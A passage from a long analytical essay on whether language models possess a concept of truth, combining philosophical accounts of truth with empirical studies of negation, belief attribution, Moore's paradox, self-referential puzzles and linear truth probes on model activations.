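Davidson and Horwich are concerned with what people think, say and infer, while functional accounts focus on whether a system has an internal state that does what a concept does. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate this approach with a "feature", a direction in a model's activation space that corresponds to some thing or property. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet.

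Four findings or arguments support the claim that this feature works like a concept of the bridge:

- It is sensitive. It becomes active for many descriptions of the bridge, in different languages, and even for pictures.
- It is specific. Other bridges and San Francisco landmarks may activate it weakly, but it reaches its highest levels only for the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general would behave differently.
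- It has effects. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge. Asked about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."
- It is open to misapplication, meaning that the model can apply it wrongly. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can assess the model's uses as correct or incorrect. Others require the state to have a function, and Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that training supplies one by selecting states for what they do.

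The third finding shows that a feature can affect what the model writes when it is forced to ten times its maximum, but it is less clear that the feature plays the same role at ordinary levels. Beckmann and Queloz also cite a stricter requirement from other philosophers, that the model must use the feature in a way that explains why it succeeds at a task. A model that answers questions about the bridge correctly might rely on something other than that feature.

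To apply these criteria to truth, we would look for a state that responds to true statements about any subject, in any wording. It would have to respond to truth itself rather than to familiarity, a confident tone or the absence of the word "not". It would also have to affect what the model does, and it would count as mistaken when it responded to a false statement. This standard is demanding, since "Snow is white" and "Kyiv is a city" share nothing obvious except being true. But some features are already quite abstract. Another feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to transit infrastructure, including trains, tunnels and wormholes.

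Horwich gives a reason to doubt that having a concept of truth requires a single state that responds to truth. He warns against treating truth as a property like being a tree, with an underlying nature for science to discover. If he is right, someone could grasp "true" through a pattern of inferences, without such a state.

Researchers might also mistake acceptance for a concept of truth, because a state that marked statements as true and affected the model's answers might only be the model's way of accepting them. As McCarthy's hypothetical program illustrates, a system can take a sentence to be true by storing it and acting on it, without thinking about truth. To distinguish them, we need cases that involve the concept without acceptance, as when a system keeps track of Ann's belief that the shop is open while treating that belief as false. Functional evidence is strongest when researchers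 can show that the model uses the same internal state in cases like this.

### Having a concept to some degree

All these accounts can sound as if a system either has a concept or lacks it. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, propose a measure that comes in degrees. They were replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that people can't really learn new concepts. Their formula is

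degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c),

where T(c) is the total amount of information it takes to specify the concept c, and R(c) is the amount that the learner still has to get from outside in order to use it. Both quantities are in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options.

Rule and Piantadosi explain the formula with word processors. On an ordinary one, a typist can produce the text of *The Hobbit* but has to supply nearly all of the information, which they estimate at about 587,000 bits. Another word processor has a button that produces the whole text, so it already contains almost everything. A third has nineteen unlabeled buttons, one for each chapter. A user can press each button once in 19! different orders, or about 122 quadrillion. Choosing the right order takes only about 57 bits, so this machine is missing very little of the book. All three can produce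 exactly the same texts, so knowing that a system could produce something tells us little about how much of it the system already has.

The texts are only an analogy, since someone can have the concept of *The Hobbit* without knowing any of its sentences. Applying the formula to truth is harder, because nobody knows how much information the concept of truth contains. If Horwich is right, it may contain fairly little, whereas on Davidson's view it is hard to separate from the concepts of belief, evidence and error. The measure also has the odd consequence that someone who is thinking of a concept possesses it completely at that moment, because she needs no further information to bring it to mind, even if she will struggle to recall it tomorrow.

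Rule and Piantadosi do propose a way to measure R(c), however, based on how many examples a learner needs and how informative they are. If a language model could learn the difference between true and false statements from a handful of examples, and then apply it to new subjects, it would probably have had most of what it needed beforehand. If it needed thousands of examples for each subject, the examples would have supplied most of it. Treating possession of the concept as a matter of degree also makes sense of mixed results. A system might handle "true" well in statements about geography but badly in statements about what people believe, and it would be misleading to say simply that it has or lacks the concept.

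### Calling a claim false and ignoring it

Vervet and rhesus monkeys respond less to the calls of group members that have repeatedly misled them. They may do this without judging the calls to be false. In *Epistemology for Beginners*, Mascaro and Morin (2015) point out a simpler explanation, that a monkey could learn to ignore a particular caller, much as a person might stop checking a broken clock.

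Judging a claim false lets us infer its denial, whereas dismissing it as uninformative teaches us nothing. Suppose an unreliable guard shouts "The gate is locked." Someone who ignores him still doesn't know whether the gate is locked, but someone who knows that the shout is false knows that the gate is unlocked and can walk through.

Mascaro and Morin tested this difference with young children. An experimenter pretends to hide a coin in one of two boxes. A puppet says the coin is in the white box, and the experimenter says this is not true. A child who trusts the puppet will choose the white box. A child who ignores the puppet has no reason to prefer either box, but a child who infers that the coin is not in the white box will choose the other one.

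Choosing the other box is not conclusive, because a child might simply avoid any box mentioned in a sentence with "not". A double denial helps rule this out. "It is not true that it is not true that the coin is in the white box" means that the coin is in the white box, but a child who only avoided boxes mentioned with "not" would choose the other one. Mascaro and Morin argue that interpreting a double denial requires thinking about a claim about a claim. Their results bear on whether the same account fits humans.

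The test is less demanding for a machine. Two "not" gates in a row turn a high voltage low and then high again, and a few lines of code could delete every pair of "It is not true that". A machine's success would therefore be stronger evidence of a concept of truth if the denials varied in wording or came from different speakers, and if the answer affected what the machine did next.

Mascaro and Morin assume that to judge a claim false, a person must be able to consider it without accepting it, and must assess how it relates to what it is about. The monkeys can ignore a caller without doing either. Davidson does both when he finds no coin in his pocket, because he still has his old belief in mind and compares it with the empty pocket.

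### Six tests

No theory discussed here requires a system to pass all six of the following tests, and a system could pass some of them by using a shortcut. For functional accounts, it also matters whether a single internal state causes the results.

1. Sorting across subjects. The system should tell true statements from false ones on subjects and in wordings that it has not met before. Functional accounts require this of an internal state, because the state has to be sensitive to truth and specific to it. Horwich does not require it, since a person can understand "true" and know very little. Davidson requires many true beliefs, but as a condition of having any beliefs at all.

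2. Inferring not-p from the falsity of p. After learning that "The coin is in the white box" is false, the system should conclude that the coin is not there, and use this conclusion elsewhere. Horwich's definition of falsity and Mascaro and Morin's account both require this inference.

3. Undoing a double denial. The system should get from "It is not true that it is not true that p" back to p. Mascaro and Morin treat this as a sign that someone can think about claims about claims. It also follows from Horwich's definition together with ordinary logic.

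4. Generalizing with "true". From "Everything she said is true" and a record of what she said, the system should draw the right conclusions about the world. If one of those conclusions turns out to be false, it should infer that not everything she said was true. This is the central test for Horwich, who thinks we have the word for this purpose.

5. Separating truth from what someone believes or says. The system should be able to report that Ann believes the shop is open, that Ben says it is, and that it is in fact closed. It should also be able to treat its own earlier answer as mistaken. Davidson's theory requires this because it makes the contrast between belief and reality essential to the concept.

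6. Letting truth govern assertion and correction. When the system asserts something, it should treat the claim's falsity as a reason to withdraw it, even if the claim was sincere and well supported when it was made. Price's theory requires this, and so does Dummett's view that the aim of making true statements is part of the concept. A system that changes its answer whenever somebody objects would not pass, because it would be responding to the objection whether or not the answer was false.

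## How language models use and judge "true" and "false" in words

The simplest way to apply these tests to a language model is to ask it questions. Recent models usually answer "Is it true that p?" correctly when p is an ordinary fact or a common mistake. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues asked 24 models 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge, and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The newest of these models told true statements from false ones more than 90% of the time, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*.

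However, a model could answer such questions by recalling memorized answers. Questions that combine truth with a negation, a belief or an assertion are more informative, because the model has to use the answer in a further step of reasoning.

### Negation

Horwich defines falsity in terms of truth and "not", so anyone who understands both can understand falsity. Early language models could not handle "not" reliably. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don't Know What Stuff Isn't* reports that Google's 2018 model BERT completed "A robin is not a" with "robin" and "bird". In 2019, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found that BERT and two other models responded as if "not" were absent. ChatGPT was better by 2023, but when Kassner told it that Alice was not born in Germany and asked whether she was born in Hamburg, which is in Germany, it replied that it didn't know. It also had trouble with double negatives,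 such as a sentence saying that Alice didn't know that she didn't know who painted the Mona Lisa. Kassner attributed the problem partly to the training text, because people seldom write down what is not the case.

Language models still had trouble with negation in 2026. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation. For example, if a model had named Madrid as the capital of Spain, they then asked it "What is not the capital of Spain?", and any other city would be a correct answer. Across questions about facts, logic puzzles and pictures, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 60%. When models changed their answers, they nearly always gave something of the right kind, such as another city.

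The models' failures follow a pattern. Taking the "not" for a slip, as a helpful reader might with such strange questions, would not explain it. Models tended to have a favorite answer to negated questions of a given kind, and they repeated the original answer more often when it was that favorite. They also repeated it more often when they were more confident of it. A person who understands the question uses her knowledge that Madrid is the capital to rule Madrid out, so being sure of it should help her. After experiments on the activations of four open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), Yoon and colleagues proposed that models do something different. The negation weakens "Madrid" and strengthens a favorite such as "Paris", but the model still answers "Madrid" if the support for it is strong enough.

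In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two possible endings for sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". Six open-weight models preferred the correct ending only 45% to 58% of the time, close to chance, although they were right more than 90% of the time without the negation. In over 95% of cases, adding the negation moved the model's preference in the right direction, but often not far enough. Later layers pushed the models toward words that usually go with "fly", and when the researchers stopped these layers from drawing on the rest of the sentence, accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%.

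So a model can have some way of handling negation and still fail a test of it, because a cruder habit overrides it. Such a model does better than one that ignores "not", but it still falls short of Horwich's account of falsity, which requires that the more acceptable a model finds "p", the less acceptable it reliably finds "not p".

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models' accuracy changed dramatically depending on whether a negation was written as a prefix or with the word "not", even though the content was the same. A system that had grasped the proposition should treat "improbable" and "not probable" alike. The paper also cites Elkins and Chun's audit of ethical decisions, in which open-source models endorsed forbidden actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. This suggests that models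 do worse as negations accumulate, though it does not test whether a model can recognize that two negations cancel out.

### What someone believes and what is true

Suzgun and colleagues' best-known question is "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The correct answer is yes, whether p is true or false. Models answered correctly 92.1% of the time when p was true but only 54.4% of the time when p was false. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou, who led the study with Suzgun, describes telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. The model replies that the idea is a myth instead of answering 10%.

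These models did much better when the false belief belonged to somebody other than the speaker, with 80.7% accuracy on sentences like "James believes that p" or "Mary believes that p". The logic is the same as for "I believe that p", so the models cannot simply lack the distinction between what a person believes and what is true. For Davidson, lacking it would mean that they have no concept of truth. A likelier explanation for the first-person errors is that the person saying "I believe" is the user, and developers train assistants to correct users' mistakes. These averages match a 2024 version of the study, so they mostly describe models that are now old.

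*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated the first-person question with ten newer and older open-weight models and varied the verb. With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember", but it reversed with "seriously doubt", where the models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false. The reversal makes sense if models more readily confirm attitudes that fit the facts, as doubting a false claim does. The user's stated confidence also mattered, in a way that logic can't explain. The five largest models did well when the user was "80% confident" of a false claim, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points when the user was "100% confident".

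Nguyen and Salim call the underlying problem task confusion: the model answers whether p is true when the user has asked whether he believes it. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, the models checked the facts in 43% of answers. When the claim was false, these answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. To test whether checking caused the errors, the researchers also changed the instructions. For verbs such as "believe" and "think", forbidding the models to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, and requiring them to check lowered it to 37%.

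The models can therefore report a false belief as a belief most of the time when the instructions make clear that this is the task. Their need for the instruction seems to be weak evidence that they lack a firm grasp of the difference between belief and truth, because the question is so odd. People don't normally forget what they believe a second after saying it, so a listener may well assume they mean to ask something more sensible. The remaining errors are harder to excuse, although the experiment did not include the strongest commercial models.

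Stories about other people avoid this problem. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested open-weight models on short texts that stated what color a character believed an object to be and what color it really was. The models were then asked about the belief, about reality, or simply about the object. They treated the simple question as a question about reality. For example, if Ben believes the box is blue but it is red, a model completing "The box is" should choose "red". Disquotation would lead us to expect this, since asking what color the box is means the same as asking what color it truly is. However, the text states the real color, so a model could also succeed by ignoring whatever comes after "believes".

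Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found that both people and 41 open-weight models were more likely to attribute a false belief to a character when the text used a verb like "think", perhaps because "John thinks so" hints that John is wrong. The verb had about as much effect on people as on a typical model. But what the character was in a position to know had a much larger effect on people than on the models, so the models were worse at the part of the task that matters for telling belief from truth.

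Knowledge differs from belief because nobody can know something false. If Mary knows that the shop is open, then the shop is open. Suzgun and colleagues found that models did not reliably make this kind of inference, especially when one person's knowledge was about another's, as in "James knows that Mary knows that p."

### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

People who assert something normally present it as something they believe. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that this makes some sentences absurd to assert even though they could be true. If it is raining and Robin doesn't believe it, other people can say so, but Robin cannot sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." If Dummett is right that the aim of making true statements is part of the concept of truth, a system with that concept should recognize that something is wrong with asserting such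 a sentence, even when it is true.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested this on twelve models, eleven of them open-weight and the twelfth Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They ran each model with and without written reasoning. From 200 propositions, they built three kinds of sentences:

- Moorean: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- Coherent: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
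- Contradictory: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

They told each model that Robin had sincerely made one of these statements and asked whether what she said made sense. Except for Haiku when it reasoned before answering, the models accepted coherent sentences most often, Moorean sentences less often, and contradictions least often. People rank the three in the same order.

Moore's paradox is famous, so a model might have memorized that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are bad. To check for this, the researchers reworded the second half of the sentences or put other text between the halves. No family of models accepted the altered sentences more often than the originals, though a few individual models did.

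They then kept the sentence and changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks each student to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Her words make sense here because she is only reading the first half aloud. The models accepted them more often than before, by 53 percentage points with reasoning and by 40 without.

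The models mostly responded to the difference between reading a sentence and asserting it. Two controls make it unlikely that the classroom made them more lenient about everything. Acceptance of the coherent sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. For "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is Moorean but does not come from the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without.

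### A fact about sentences or a requirement on speakers?

Zheng and colleagues next asked how the models reach these verdicts. A listener could work out what Robin means by considering what would lead a speaker to choose her words. The Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical theory of conversation, expresses this as

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s).

Here u is what Robin says, and s is a situation she might be in, including the facts, her evidence, her beliefs and whether she is asserting anything. P(s) is how likely s was before she spoke, and S(u | s) is how likely a speaker in s is to say u. The listener's probability for the situation, L(s | u), is proportional to P(s) times S(u | s). If a speaker in s would never say u, S(u | s) is zero, and a listener who hears u should rule s out.

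The researchers described twelve situations. They asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things in each one, which gave them the model's expectations about speakers. Separately, they told the model what Robin had said and asked how likely she was to be in each situation.

The two sets of answers were often inconsistent. In one situation, Robin has checked something and has good evidence for it, but a feeling stops her from believing it. For example, she might know that a glass skywalk has passed every inspection and still expect to fall. Most of the models predicted that Robin would assert only what she believed, even against her evidence. They predicted that she would say that it is not safe, and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is". But when the researchers told the same models that Robin had said the Moorean sentence, the models treated this situation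 as a possible explanation.

When the models did not reason, each family showed this kind of mismatch in an average of 2% to 34% of the situations where it could have occurred. When they did reason, the family averages were 27% to 58%. The opposite mismatch, in which a model expected Robin to say the sentence but rejected it when she did, was rarer.

In 70% of their written reasoning about Robin's sentence without context, the models rejected it by citing a rule, such as Moore's paradox or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief. In contexts where the sentence was acceptable, they usually reinterpreted it, for example as a report of what her notes said. They never reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was entitled to assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

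The mismatch is good evidence that the models don't interpret Robin by working out what a speaker in her position would say. But it doesn't show that they have learned only a fact about sentences. If they had, their verdict would not have changed when Robin was reading from a worksheet. The principle that sincere assertion implies belief is also a requirement on speakers. A model that recalls this principle but applies it unevenly has still learned something about assertion, even if only as a student learns a rule from a textbook.

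In most of the mismatches, the model predicted that Robin would not say the sentence but treated it as something she might have said. People are often more tolerant as listeners than as speakers. For example, someone who would never say "I could care less" can still tell what a friend means by it. In the skywalk case, Zheng and colleagues count the Moorean sentence as acceptable because Robin has grounds for both halves. By that standard, the models interpreted her correctly but were wrong about what she would say. The study compares the models with people only on how they rank sentences, so it leaves open whether people's expectations about speakers would match their interpretations any better.

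The two sets of answers matched completely in four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting. One of the four involved reasoning, so reasoning does not always produce a mismatch. But the researchers left unclear ratings out of the count, so a model with vague expectations had fewer chances to contradict itself. The written reasoning is also weak evidence, because Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reflect how a model reached its verdict.

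A more cautious conclusion is that the models have learned a rule linking assertion with belief, including that it does not apply to reading aloud, but have not connected it well with their predictions of what people will say. A model could also apply the rule perfectly to Robin's assertions and still stand by its own answers after learning that they were false. It is a separate question whether a model can make assertions at all.

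### Defining, producing and judging

Models can also explain other concepts that, like Moore's paradox, they apply unevenly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed on 40% of the tasks that involved producing examples or editing text to make it an example. They also misclassified roughly 28% of the examples they were asked to recognize, where guessing would have been wrong half the time. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognized that they didn't rhyme.

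Mancoridis and colleagues name this pattern after Potemkin villages, which were supposedly façades with nothing behind them. They argue that we can judge a person's grasp of haiku from a definition and a few examples because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways, and good questions rule those out. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, then a model's correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence that it understands the concept. The assumption about people is plausible for haiku but less so for the sunk cost fallacy, another concept in the paper, since a person can define it well and still fail to spot it in her own decisions.

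Truth was not one of the 32 concepts, and the models are now old. The argument is still relevant to truth because the definition of truth is easy to learn. The disquotation pattern is short and appears in many philosophy texts, so a model's ability to recite it is almost no evidence that the model has a concept of truth. The ability to make the inferences Horwich cares about, such as inferring the quality of eels from Oscar's reliability, is better evidence.

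Disquotation also requires a speaker's claims to agree with her judgments. Someone who says that the gate is locked should call "The gate is locked" true. If she doesn't, she has either changed her mind or is not using "true" in the ordinary way. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested this kind of agreement for 491 concepts other than truth. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something with a certain property, and then asked each model whether its own result had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when producing examples of a concept and 0.67 when producing non-examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, described the six-yard line on a soccer field, listed attributes such as being clearly marked, and then denied that the line had all of them.

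Higher consistency may not indicate better understanding. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed in a collection of medical cases. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for differences in medical knowledge. Within a single model, though, mistakes were not more common on the concepts it handled more consistently. The study covered only ten models and does not show that consistency causes mistakes.

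The result makes sense because a model with the same wrong idea when it writes and when it checks will approve its own error every time. The link with medical mistakes became much weaker when the researchers left out one test, which checks whether a model will produce an answer supported by incomplete reasoning and then endorse it. A concept of truth requires agreement between a system's claims and its judgments, but that agreement is far from enough, because the system must also be able to discover that a claim it made is false.

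### The liar sentence and circular claims

Sentences about themselves are a harder test of "true" and "false" than ordinary claims, and in 2024 most models could not reliably judge even those that involve no paradox. *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) asked models to judge sentences such as "The penultimate word in this sentence is sentence", which is false because the penultimate word is "is". Nearly all the models performed close to chance. GPT-4 scored in the 60% range, while people without special training scored 89% to 93%. But the models did just as badly on similar sentences about other sentences, so they probably struggled more with counting and locating words than with self-reference.

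The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", has no consistent truth value. A model could easily have read this somewhere, and might call any circular use of "true" a paradox. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, devised a way to find out, using circular claims that are not paradoxical. Here is one of his examples:

- A says that B is true.
- B says that C is false.
- C says that A is false and B is true.

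Only one assignment works, although A depends on B, B depends on C, and C depends on A. If B is true, then A is true and C is false, which is consistent because C's claim is false when A is true. If B is false, then A is false and C must be true, but C says that B is true, which is a contradiction. So A and B are true, and C is false.

Bae gave four open-weight models 56 such puzzles, each with a single solution, and let them answer "true", "false", "underdetermined" or "inconsistent". He also made a non-circular version of each puzzle by replacing some of the references with their truth values in the solution. The models got 72% of the non-circular versions right but 32% of the circular ones, and they wrongly answered "inconsistent" 31 percentage points more often on the circular ones.

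Difficulty alone doesn't explain this error. When Bae rewrote the circular puzzles as lists of logical conditions without any claims about truth, accuracy fell to 18%, but the models answered "inconsistent" far less often. They answered "inconsistent" for 64% of the circular puzzles that had no solution and for 43% of those that had at least one. Much of their apparent success with paradoxes therefore came from a tendency to answer "inconsistent" whenever claims about truth were circular.

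Horwich's treatment of the liar paradox keeps as many instances of disquotation as it can, whereas these models in effect gave up many harmless ones. The word "true" does not seem to cause the problem, though. Bae also wrote versions of the puzzles about switches that were on or off instead of claims that were true or false, and the models found just as many nonexistent contradictions.

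## How true and false statements differ inside a language model

A language model's activations may contain information about what is true even when the model misjudges a negated or circular claim. Researchers look for this information by training probes, which are classifiers that take the activations as input. The probes can usually separate true statements from false ones, but researchers disagree about whether the probes detect one notion of truth, several, or something that only tends to accompany truth.

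### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability that the statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the formula

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the activation for one statement, μ is the average activation of the training statements, and w is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying each number in w by the matching number in h − μ and adding the products. The function σ converts this total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive total gives a value near 1, and a large negative total gives a value near 0.

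Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a model produces these activations for four statements, so that μ = (3, 1):

| Statement | h | h − μ | Score | p(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (4, 4) | (1, 3) | 7 | 0.999 |
| Rome is in Italy | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Paris is in Italy | (2, 0) | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.05 |
| Rome is in France | (2, −2) | (−1, −3) | −7 | 0.001 |

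To choose the weights, we can subtract the average activation of the false statements, (2, −1), from that of the true ones, (4, 3). The result is (2, 4), and halving it gives w = (1, 2), which points the same way. The score for "Paris is in France" is then 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) calls a probe built this way a mass-mean probe. Poulis and colleagues instead use logistic regression, which gradually adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. Either way, w gives a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

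Researchers then test the probe on new statements. If "Madrid is in Spain" has the activation (4, 1.5), its score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. In Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, each activation contains 4,096 numbers, and Poulis and colleagues train a probe on 1,116 statements about cities. The probe has one weight for each number, and with more weights than training statements, it can easily fit its training set, so only its performance on new statements is informative.

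A common measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe separates the two groups perfectly but in the wrong order, with every false statement scored above every true one.

Researchers also have to choose which token's activation to read, and at which layer. Most use the last token of the statement, often the period, because each token's activation can draw only on that token and the ones before it. *How Context Shapes Truth* reports that accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model tested.

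People label the statements used to train a probe as true or false, and training favors any weights that reproduce those labels. The probe may therefore detect any property that the true statements in the training set share and the false ones lack.

### Early results and the trouble with "not"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes and repeats an early experiment by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat," and recorded the activations of a Facebook model with 6.7 billion weights. They then trained probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear ones, to tell true statements from false ones. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, and the probes did fairly well.

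Collin Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without using labels. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) recounts that they relied on the logical relation between a statement and its negation. Exactly one of the two should be true, so they searched for a direction along which the two statements in each pair fell on opposite sides. A method without labels can find such a direction but cannot tell which side is true, the same problem that arose with the logic gate's two voltages. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own similar method.

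Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported that linear probes were enough to tell true statements from false ones, and that probes trained on one subject worked on others. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared their results with those of classifiers given only the wording of the statements. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, these classifiers did about as well as guessing. In the most impressive result, probes trained on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers correctly classified 97% of statements about what Spanish words mean in English, compared with 49% for the wording classifier. The probes were tested in Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights.

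Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have little in common besides truth and falsity, so this result is good evidence that the probes found something general. But the result depended on training with both "larger" and "smaller". A probe trained only on "larger than" statements sorted just 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly in the 13-billion-weight model and 55% in the bigger one. Garg found that wording alone was enough to sort the "larger than" statements almost perfectly, but that the same cues failed on every "smaller than" statement. For example, a statement that starts with a big number is usually true if it continues "is larger than" and usually false if it continues "is smaller than". The probe had probably learned a similar cue.

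Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure with negation. They used Azaria and Mitchell's method to train probes on LLaMA 30B, an older model from Meta, and the probes classified about 82% of scientific facts correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training set, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

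In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation for this failure. They found two directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones. The general direction separates them in the same way whether or not they contain "not". The other, which they called the polarity direction, reverses the order for negated statements, so true negated statements lie where false plain ones do.

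We can see how this makes a probe fail by adding two negated statements to the earlier example. Suppose that, after we subtract the average, the true statement "Paris is not in Italy" has the activation (1, −2) and the false statement "Paris is not in France" has (−1, 2). With the weights (1, 2), the true statement scores 1 − 4 = −3 and the false one scores −1 + 4 = 3, so the probe gets both wrong. The first number alone would have sorted all six statements correctly, but training on plain statements gave more weight to the second number because it separated those statements by a wider margin.

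The polarity direction may track something quite simple, such as whether the model associates the city with the country. Paris goes with France in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". When the city and country are associated, an affirmative sentence is almost always true and a negated one is almost always false. A probe that relied on this association would be detecting a proxy, a property that usually accompanies truth but can occur without it.

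### Early layers, middle layers and harder statements

Poulis and colleagues argue that Bürger and colleagues measured the model partway through a calculation. They trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and did the same for three other Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. At layer 4, a probe trained on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was already almost perfect on new plain statements. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning that it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on plain statements worked on both kinds.

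The researchers also measured the share of truth-related variation in the activations that each of Bürger's directions explained. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. By layer 16, the general direction explained more, and the polarity direction's share was falling.

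We would expect this if the early layers registered that Paris and Australia don't go together, and later layers took the "not" into account. The early signal is a proxy for truth. The signal in the middle layers is a better candidate for part of a concept of truth, because it follows the whole statement. It meets a small part of the requirement that a system infer not-p from the falsity of p. However, the experiment used short sentences with a single "not", and the researchers did not compare the activations with the models' answers. A clear signal in the middle layers is compatible with the mistakes models make about negation when they write.

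Statements that require counting or arithmetic gave worse results. One counting statement was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." True and false statements of this kind separated only in later layers, and even a probe trained on them reached an AUROC of just 0.82. Probes did almost perfectly on lists of two cities, probably because the model can check whether both are in the country without counting, but their performance dropped once the list had three. Correct and incorrect sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" also separated late, and sums with two or three operations separated poorly.

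These failures are only weak evidence against a single notion of truth. If the model never works out how many of the cities are in Germany, its activations won't encode whether the statement is true, so a probe can't find it. A person who can't do a long sum in her head can still have the concept of truth. But a failure to count doesn't easily explain why a probe trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57 on five-city lists, when one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The activations did contain some information about whether the longer statements were correct, and the two-city probe missed it. That information could be a separate truth signal for counting, or only a rough cue specific to long lists.

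The same study contains good evidence for a shared signal. At layer 25, a probe trained only on one-step sums separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96, although the two kinds of statement look very different. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement raised the figure to 1.0. With the question added, a probe trained on two-step sums, which had carried over poorly to cities without it, reached 0.96.

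That question also changed the directions. For simple facts about cities, the probes trained with and without it pointed almost at right angles, and at some layers a probe trained without the question did much worse when it was included. Perhaps a model computes something when asked about correctness that it doesn't compute when it merely reads, much as people often read sentences without considering whether they are true. If so, a probe trained in one setting might measure something else in another, and the researcher might not notice.

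### Five kinds of truth and sycophantic answers

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of statements on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. They collected examples of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
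- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, such as "I told the jury the correct information"

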